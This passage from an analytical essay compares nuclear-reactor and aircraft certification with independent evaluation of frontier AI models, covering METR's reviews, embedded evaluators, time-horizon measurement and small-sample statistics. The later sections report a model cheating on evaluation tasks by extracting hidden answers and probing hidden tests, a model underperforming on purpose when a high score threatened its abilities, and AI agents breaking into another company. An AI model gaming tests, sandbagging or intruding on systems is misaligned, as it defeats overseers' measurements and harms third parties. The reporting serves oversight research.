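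Boeing and the FAA said the certification had complied with the rules, which the House committee took as a sign that the rules were inadequate. Boeing also acknowledged mistakes and said it had strengthened its safety organization. In a 2021 agreement to settle a criminal charge, it admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided what training crews needed. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two who was tried. The FAA's administrator conceded errors in its oversight, and the agency accepted all 14 of the inspector general's 2021 recommendations.

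A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary, however, judged delegation effective in January 2020 and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. The committee was partly right, because an FAA engineer who read the same outdated assessment would have missed the same fault. But delegation also left the FAA with few people who knew the aircraft well enough to notice that the assessment was out of date. European regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's approval when they first certified the MAX, but they reviewed the design and flew tests themselves before letting it fly again in January 2021.

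### Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

AI developers have begun to invite outsiders to review their safety arguments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

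METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument and agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most cautious answer available was a chance below 50 percent. That answer could mean 1 percent or 40 percent, and asking a thousand employees the same question would not narrow the range.

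Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Still, as with the reactor samples, only the unwelcome results were checked again, so an employee who had misread the question and answered too low would have gone unnoticed.

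METR found the weaknesses in the survey by reading its questions, and learned of the missing answer from Anthropic in correspondence. It accepted the conclusion because of stronger evidence: its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic planned to correct the miscounted answer, so METR published both its original review and a second version that assumed the correction. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see what the review changed.

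METR received the supporting material on 6 March 2026 and published its review on 8 May, long after the model's release. The review could improve the next risk report, but it came too late to affect the decision it examined. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or request redactions, but did neither.

Other checks have gone further than reading a risk report. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included access to the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities, which no one could have found from reading alone.

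### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have usually tested a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, says that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

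In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, but the two companies have carried out these promises differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The last exclusion could matter if a danger came from the architecture.

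OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

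Several researchers said the access fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and may talk freely only to staff on an approved list. In the same article, OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to others.

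Boeing's certification failed partly because the people reading the safety assessment did not know about the change to MCAS. An evaluator who can ask any engineer what has changed since the company wrote its report has a fair chance of discovering such a change, but one who must choose engineers from a list will discover it only if someone on the list knows about it.

The time available also limits a check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

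### Payment, selection and publication

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, to act as one of its evaluators. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend on it financially, and has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

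Outside funding removes the financial pressure on evaluators, but both companies still choose who evaluates them, so a nonprofit that wants access next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member and decides on each request for more access. It has legitimate reasons to screen people who will see its secrets, and Transluce has agreed only to screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge whether a refusal affected the result.

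Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs approval before it publishes. METR is in the highest, and Anthropic can't veto its findings or require redactions outside narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

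OpenAI's terms are stricter. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from false rumors, but it also lets the company block evidence that comes only from employees. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from Transluce about a model before its release, which is when a decision about a deployment threshold is due.

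Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such delays are common for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers. They are harder to justify for a faulty risk estimate, since an attacker gains little from learning that a company's survey was badly worded.

### Power to stop a release

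Neither company has announced terms that let an outside evaluator stop a release. Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison describes METR's access better than its authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. But examiners' reports are normally confidential, while METR can publish its findings so customers, investors and legislators can respond.

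OpenAI comes closest to a power to block through the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will give the committee the complete, unredacted findings, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. But the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, so any decision to delay would still be internal, even if it relied on outside evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the effort may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in such decisions.

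The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September 2026, does not change this. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cites its new programme as support for that pledge. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord while falling short of what Altman promised earlier the same month.

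A legal audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois SB 315, ensures that a company must have a checker, but doesn't by itself make the checker independent. US law has required public companies to have their accounts audited since the 1930s, and the companies generally choose and pay their auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors.

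The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 takes up that second idea. AI auditors would have to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and accept complaints about misconduct. The bill would not require any developer to hire an auditor. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers an incentive instead. It would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. A certifier could have withheld that legal protection, whereas METR and Apollo have nothing similar to withhold. But if developers can choose among several certifiers, a strict one will lose business to a lenient one unless the state checks the certifiers' work and is willing to revoke a designation.

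## Collecting data after the revision and reversing it if they disagree

Even a fully independent checker can use only the data available when a decision is due, so when data are sparse, some mistaken revisions will pass a careful check. With three measurements, the NRC's mean-deviation test usually misses a trend curve that is 30 °F too low, but it usually catches the error with eight. The best chance of catching such an error therefore often comes after approval, when the operator takes five more measurements.

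Someone has to schedule those measurements, because an operator that already has its approval gains little from them and could have its plant closed if the results are bad.

The regulator should also say beforehand which result would reverse the revision. Otherwise the operator can dismiss a bad sample as faulty, and the plant's opponents can present ordinary scatter as proof of danger. The regulator should choose that result carefully, because single measurements of most welds scatter widely. If one sample 30 °F above the curve were enough, a sound weld would lose its approval about one time in eight.

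Finally, missing the schedule must have a consequence. Otherwise, an operator that expects bad news does best by postponing the test. US reactor operators have had sampling schedules for decades, but many have postponed their last samples. Over the same period, the NRC's staff found that the trend curve fails at high doses.

### A curve that flattens too early

The trend curve in the 1985 rule also appears in Regulatory Guide 1.99, the NRC guidance of May 1988 that operators use to set limits for everyday operation. The curve's developers had 177 measurements, too few of them at high doses to show how the curve should behave there. The predicted shift levels off as the dose rises. For the imaginary weld in the earlier examples, it rises only from 320 to 338 °F when the dose increases from 6 to 10 units. Above about 25 units, the formula implies that more neutrons make the steel less brittle.

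NRC staff compared the curve with a larger set of measurements. Rudland, Hiser and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective*, report that the curve begins to underpredict embrittlement at about 3 units and that the error becomes statistically significant at 6. This evidence comes from plates and forgings, and there were too few high-dose measurements of welds to support any conclusion about them. The measurements also scatter more than the guide's standard deviation implies. About 19 percent lie more than two of those standard deviations from the curve, compared with an expected 5 percent or so.

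Rudland and colleagues projected that 60 percent of pressurized-water reactors would pass 3 units within 80 years of operation and that 25 percent would pass 6. Two weeks later, *RPV Embrittlement* (Rudland, 2022) put the share passing 6 units at 34 percent of pressurized-water reactors, or 22 percent of all US reactors. After 60 years the shares are only 9 and 6 percent, so most of the reactors projected to pass 6 units would do so later than that.

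### Low calculated risk and a shrinking margin

To find out how much the error matters, the staff studied about 200 pieces of steel from 21 plants, most of them older plants with high doses. Replacing the 1988 curve with the ASTM curve that NuScale had wanted to use raised the estimated reference temperature by up to 120 °F for some pieces. The increase was at most about 60 °F for the piece that sets each plant's limit, and the estimate fell for many welds at lower doses.

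The staff then used the risk model behind the NRC's alternative rule to calculate how often a pressurized thermal shock would crack through each vessel's wall after 80 years. All 21 plants were below the target of one crack per million reactor-years. The table gives the results for three of them in the same unit. These estimates are deliberately high, taken from the 95th percentile.

| Plant | 1988 curve | ASTM curve | Curve in the 2010 rule |
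|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | 0.063 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.0011 | 0.026 |
| C | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 |

Rudland and colleagues write that every plant is at less than a tenth of the target. That holds for the two newer curves, but the 1988 curve puts plant B at over a third of the target. The choice of curve changes plant B's figure by a factor of more than 300. The results are therefore good evidence that these plants meet the target, but they don't reliably show by how much.

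The staff worried more about normal operation. Whenever operators heat or cool a reactor, they must keep the pressure below a limit that depends on the temperature, and they calculate this limit from the predicted embrittlement. If a vessel has a crack a quarter of the way through its wall and the operator cools it as fast as the limit allows, the chance that it fails exceeds one in a million when the prediction is more than 20 °F too low. The staff expected this combination of crack and cooldown to be so rare that the yearly risk would stay below one in a million, at least for errors up to 100 °F. But where an operator has tested samples only at low doses, the error could exceed 150 °F by year 80, and the risk could then exceed the target, though the staff had no evidence that it did at any plant.

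Safety margins exist partly to cover what a risk model leaves out, such as differences in how each vessel was made and how its operators run it. An underprediction uses up some of that margin, and without recent samples from the same vessel, nobody can tell how much. This is why the staff found that margins were eroding even though the calculated risk was low. They were highly confident that plants were safe at the time but were concerned about operation beyond 60 years.

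### How operators postpone the samples

The steel samples sit in capsules inside the vessel. The standard for withdrawing them dates from 1982, when nobody planned to run a reactor for more than 40 years. It lets an operator leave the last capsule in place until its neutron dose reaches twice what the wall will receive by the end of the vessel's life, and then store it untested. Operators have taken "life" to mean the current licence period. With an 80-year licence, the last capsule could therefore stay in until it had received the dose the wall would receive in 160 years. In the extreme case that Rudland and colleagues describe, a plant's samples would cover 15 of its 72 years at full power.

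Operators need the NRC's approval to change the schedule, but this is a weak safeguard. After a Commission decision about the Perry plant, the NRC told its staff in 1997 to check only whether a change conforms to the standard. Staff can't refuse a change on the grounds that it would leave a long gap in the data. Rudland lists one capsule at Turkey Point that the operator had delayed four times and others at Robinson, Surry and North Anna that operators had delayed twice, though operators at some plants had delayed none.

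Operators have a good technical reason to delay withdrawing a capsule, because it collects a higher dose the longer it stays in the reactor, and high-dose measurements are scarce. EPRI (2025), the electricity industry's research institute, says that more of them may be needed to confirm the trend curves. An industry programme should supply 27, but only after 2028. However, an operator that counts the same capsule towards its 40-year, 60-year and 80-year requirements gets one late measurement instead of three, and may go decades without any.

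Late samples may not correct the prediction even if the operator tests them, because under the 1988 guide, measurements can be rejected for disagreeing with the curve they were supposed to test. An operator fits the curve to its own samples by scaling it up or down, without changing its shape. Rudland and colleagues show how this can go wrong by adding invented high-dose results to one reactor's real data. The flat curve can't pass through both the early and the late samples, so some late ones are more than 56 °F away from it. The data then count as not credible, and the operator goes back to the general curve, which in this example is even further below the late samples. The larger margin used with non-credible data would make up some of the difference.

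### Four years towards a new rule

In March 2022, the staff asked the Commission for permission to write a rule that would correct the curve at high doses and require later samples. Chairman Christopher Hanson voted to approve the request in October (*Chairman Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0019*, 2022). The next vote came in April 2024 and the last in July 2025 (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2025). Commissioner Crowell wrote that the NRC must keep ageing plants within "well-understood regimes" (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-22-0019*).

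On 15 July 2025 the Commission endorsed the staff's plan and added instructions, which Poehler summarizes. The rule should ensure, as far as practicable, that samples cover the whole period a plant intends to run. The staff should also explore whether artificial intelligence could analyse existing embrittlement data to supplement new samples. The rule should not unnecessarily limit operators to a single calculation or model. Marzano (2025), in *Commissioner Marzano Vote Comments on SECY-22-0019*, had asked for this flexibility because the rule would then need fewer exemptions and revisions as knowledge improves.

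Marzano's reason is sound, but the provision gives operators a choice that can change the result, as the figures for plants A and B show. The NRC could keep the benefit and remove most of the danger by making each operator name its model before anyone opens the next capsule.

The staff published their preliminary technical views on 2 June 2026 in a white paper, NRC's *Potential Changes to Embrittlement And Surveillance Requirements For High-Fluence Nuclear Power Plants* (2026). Two weeks later the rule still had no schedule, because the staff had to coordinate it with other priorities. The NRC's agenda for its meeting on 17 November includes trend curves, direct measurements of the steel's toughness and "flexibilities" in the sampling programme. The delay has probably done little harm so far, since few reactors will pass 6 units before their sixtieth year. But the new rule may come too late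 to require the capsules that operators postpone in the meantime.

### Diablo Canyon Unit 1

Diablo Canyon Unit 1, a pressurized-water reactor on the California coast, went about two decades between tests. Severance and MacDonald (2023), who criticize the plant's safety case, date the earlier tests to 2003. The owner, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), then repeatedly postponed withdrawing the next capsule, Capsule B. Some of the delay may have been involuntary, since earlier attempts to remove the capsule failed. PG&E had also agreed in 2016 to retire the reactor in November 2024, which made data about later years seem less useful. In September 2022 a state law allowed the reactor to run until 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Diablo Canyon receives licence renewals*.

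The environmental group Friends of the Earth (2023) filed a petition about the vessel on 14 September 2023. PG&E applied for a 20-year licence renewal that November. The following March, the petitioners' expert, Digby Macdonald (2024), declared that Unit 1 should close until PG&E had withdrawn Capsule B and other tests had given reasonable assurance that the vessel was safe.

The old licence expired in November 2024, but the reactor kept running under a rule that lets a plant operate while the NRC considers a timely renewal application. In a passage quoted by Mothers for Peace (2025), a local group that opposes the plant, a federal appeals court said on 17 January 2025 that it shared the petitioners' concerns about the repeated postponements. The court noted that the last credible data from Unit 1 were even older than the last test, and warned that a renewed licence might face a legal challenge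 if PG&E delayed Capsule B again.

PG&E withdrew the capsule in April 2025. The NRC issued its safety evaluation of the renewal that June, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Diablo Canyon licence extended*. On 2 April 2026 the NRC (2026) announced that it had renewed the licence to November 2044. PG&E's report on Capsule B reached the NRC in June 2026, two months after the renewal, and found that the vessel would continue to meet the requirements. Hayes (2026), the NRC's senior inspector at the plant, said in the presentation *Current Status* that the NRC expected to finish reviewing the report by 1 October and would publish its assessment. KCBX's *Safety committee reviews embrittlement data from Diablo Canyon* (2026), a local radio report of 23 October, covers the results in some detail but mentions no NRC verdict.

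PG&E maintains that it has complied with the rules throughout and followed industry guidance on vessel safety. Its *Testing Results Further Support Diablo Canyon Safety and Reliability* (2026) says that extensive earlier analyses had already shown both of the plant's reactors to be safe for another 20 years, and that Capsule B confirmed this for Unit 1. On this view, the test was a further check on a conclusion that already had enough support.

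Mothers for Peace says that the builders used faulty material in Unit 1's vessel, making the vessel especially vulnerable to embrittlement, and that a brittle vessel could shatter and cause a meltdown. The group argued that nobody could know whether the reactor was safe to run without a recent test. On this view, the earlier analyses could not replace a measurement PG&E had put off for so long.

The results so far support PG&E's view that the vessel is safe. Westinghouse, which PG&E hired, broke the samples and measured the energy this took. Mark Kirk, an engineer hired by a state-created safety committee, found the results credible and said they show that the vessel will meet federal standards until at least 2045. Raluca Scarlat, a nuclear engineer on the committee, agreed that the plant is safe to operate but wanted evidence of how Westinghouse had handled the samples after they left the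 capsule. The committee voted for more review. State assembly member Dawn Addis supported third-party verification because she did not think people could simply accept what PG&E, Westinghouse or the NRC told them.

The petitioners have the better case on the order of events. The NRC renewed the licence in April, before it had the Capsule B report, although the court had called the capsule a key source of data for the renewal period. The favourable result does not change this, since nobody outside the testing programme could have relied on it then. Waiting would have done little harm, because the reactor could keep running on its old licence. In the NRC's defence, its rules did not make renewal depend on the report, and it could still have ordered changes after a bad result. It may not have known in April that the report was only two months away. But renewing first meant that, after a bad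 result, the NRC would have had to argue for restrictions on a plant with an 18-year licence, instead of PG&E having to argue for the licence.

### Approvals that lapse

Putting an expiry date on an approval is a simple way to make the regulated party produce new data, but it only works if something less favourable takes effect when the date passes. The date alone was not enough at Diablo Canyon, where the reactor continued to run on the same terms after its licence expired.

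The NRC could impose a milder consequence than a shutdown, which regulators would hesitate to order over a stuck capsule. At two units of dose, the imaginary weld met the old limit only because credible samples had reduced its margin. The NRC could let this reduction last only until the wall's dose exceeds the highest dose of any sample tested. If the operator had not tested another sample by then, the full margin would return and the weld would no longer meet the limit. Nobody would have to prove that the vessel was unsafe or that the operator was at fault. An operator well below the limit could accept the larger margin and test later.

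The regulator should treat postponing a measurement as a change to the approval, and judge whether the approval is still justified without that measurement. Under NRC guidance for plants running to 80 years, postponing the required capsule test to reach a higher dose is already unacceptable. But guidance does not bind operators, who can later change their commitments. A binding rule would create work for the NRC and operators, and many postponements are harmless. The NRC could limit the reviews to cases in which the vessel wall would, before the new test date, exceed the highest dose already tested.

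Regulators also need to be able to tighten a threshold as easily as they loosen it, which US law makes difficult. Unlike the optional 2010 criterion, a stricter curve for existing plants would be a new requirement, so the NRC would normally have to show that the added safety justifies the cost. It can skip this step if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, but its staff have said that the current rules are sufficient for now. A gradual loss of margin may therefore go uncorrected until it is serious enough to meet that exception.

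A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the stricter terms into the original approval. An operator that chooses the looser criterion would agree from the start to return to the old one if it misses a test or a test produces a stated result. The regulator would then not have to justify a new requirement, because the operator had already accepted the condition.

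## What the measurements behind AI thresholds can support

A regulator can tie an approval to a future test only if the test can show which side of the limit a system is on. Reactor operators know how much their temperature measurements vary, but AI developers must judge from a few hundred test tasks, some small trials and staff opinions whether a model could help someone commit a kind of attack that may never have happened.

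### From test results to a finding

Developers usually begin with automated tasks, which are easy to repeat. A model answers questions about viruses, writes software or tries to break into a simulated network, and a program scores the result. If the model fails tasks much easier than the dangerous one, the developer can conclude that it has not reached the threshold. Once the model passes them, the developer needs other evidence. It can run a trial in which some people work with the model and others without it, or ask experts for their judgment, as Anthropic did when it surveyed 16 employees. Someone at the company then has to weigh these results, and there is no agreed formula for doing so.

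All these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first try a model on a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix failures unrelated to ability. After the main test, they also check whether the model was allowed enough text to work with. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version alongside the final one, presumably so that METR would not mistake refusals for inability.

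A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, but a model that fails may have done so only because the testers gave up too early. More effort to elicit a model's abilities usually raises its score, so a developer that hopes to stay below a threshold has a reason to limit that effort.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how much work a model can do without help. The time horizon is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete with 50% probability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model takes to complete it.

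METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts 80 percent success on tasks of about 1.2 hours and 33 percent on tasks of 40 hours. The 40-hour prediction is an extrapolation, because METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

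The suite has few long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. About 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take 6 hours or 30. The results for earlier models also depended on a small number of tasks, though shorter ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range that decided the results for 2025.

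The resulting intervals are wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The second interval lies entirely within the first. Because both models attempted the same task suite, a direct comparison would be more precise than the overlap suggests, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In an earlier note (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors complained that many people overstate the measure's precision.

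In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its method. It had fitted the curves with a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less. METR (2026) then tested how much other defensible choices would matter.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
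|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

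Giving Opus 4.6 credit for easy tasks that it failed lowers its horizon rather than raising it, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Most of the choices in the table leave the estimate inside the published interval, and METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of them, often a factor of two in either direction. But every change in the table lowers the estimate, so for the strongest models the published figure is more likely to be too high than too low. Outsiders can check much of this because METR publishes its data and code.

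### When the model cheats

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
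|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. But that method assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, which the run doesn't show, while counting cheating as success assumes it could have. More runs would not help METR choose between these methods, but METR could fix the loopholes and repeat the tasks.

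METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, because neither the other test scores OpenAI had shared nor the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol was far ahead of other models. In effect, METR used the trend as a prior, which is reasonable when the direct measurement is this poor. But a prior built from steady progress would make METR slow to recognize a sudden jump, which is one of the things the threshold is meant to catch.

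### Benchmarks and real research

Even a precise time horizon would describe only tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and can be scored by a program. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates its agents' success rate on its researchers' actual work. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Because the agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, their time horizon on this kind of work was a few hours at most, though the best models had passed 16 hours on METR's suite months earlier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that forecasts built on METR's measure overstate what AI can do by a large and growing margin.

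For a threshold about automating AI research, OpenAI's figures are closer to the danger. But OpenAI itself estimated both how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. A developer could therefore find its model nearly at the threshold or far from it, depending on which tasks it thought mattered most.

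METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks resemble real research more closely, but people have to grade them, so there will probably be fewer results and more disagreement about each one.

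### Ten runs of a network attack

Cyberattack tests use even smaller samples. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of the model did so in 6 of 10. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 percent confidence intervals for the success rates are about 7 to 65 percent and 26 to 88 percent, respectively. The newer version may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence of it. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in total, their results would still differ by at least three successes about 37 percent of the time.

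If the threshold depends on whether a model can complete such an attack at all, ten runs may still be enough to show that it can, since that takes only one genuine success. The exact success rate also matters less because an attacker can try again. At a rate of 7 percent, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. But if all ten runs had failed, a success rate of up to 31 percent would still have been plausible, so a developer cannot use ten runs to show that the capability is absent.

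Neither result applies directly to a well-defended company, because nobody was defending AISI's network.

Many published evaluations report error bars that would hide this uncertainty. The textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard 95 percent confidence interval, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), runs from 2 to 58 percent for 3 successes in 10 trials. For 0 in 10 it has no width, as if ten failures proved that success was impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula makes small evaluations look much more certain than they are. The paper recommends alternatives that are just as easy to compute, including a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible. For 3 in 10, the Bayesian interval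 runs from 11 to 61 percent.

Later in 2025, AISI researchers published *HiBayES*, a method for evaluations whose results fall into groups, such as repeated runs of the same task. It uses partial pooling, the technique described earlier for reactor steels. To compute an interval from grouped results, METR resamples families of related tasks, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task.

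### A trial with 153 novices

Human trials come closer to measuring the harm because they test what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

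Four people in the group with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the group without it. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of completing the sequence to about a fifth to AI nearly tripling it. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They would have needed roughly 630 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate for the core sequence.

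The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks, but only weak evidence that they gave no help. It cannot show what models released in 2026 would do, and no comparable laboratory trial of those models has appeared. Recruiting and supervising novices takes months, so developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results are out. The trial also leaves open how much AI helps people who already have some training, who may be the greater danger.

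### Problems that more runs do not cure

Testers can easily rerun a model on the same task, but a rerun adds less information than a run on a new task. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time and failed another third every time. Suppose a model did the same on METR's 31 long tasks and passed each of the remaining tasks half the time. Six runs of each task would give 186 results, but these would contain only as much information about long tasks in general as one run on each of 43 different tasks. A thousand runs of each task would raise that figure from 43 to 46, while adding ten new tasks with six runs each would raise it to 57.

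The same applies even more strongly to AISI's ten runs, which all took place on one network. A thousand runs on that network would give a very precise estimate of the model's success rate there, but almost no information about its success rate on other networks. Real targets differ in their software, defences and mistakes, so the relevant sample size is closer to the number of networks than to the number of runs.

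A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In 2024 Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that a score above 50 percent would lead the developer to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34 percent, but it scored 99 percent when the document gave it a reason to do well. The experiment shows that a low score doesn't always mean low ability. Repeating the test under the same conditions would only confirm the low score. Apollo had planted the incentive where the model would find it, so the experiment doesn't show that models underperform in this way in ordinary evaluations.

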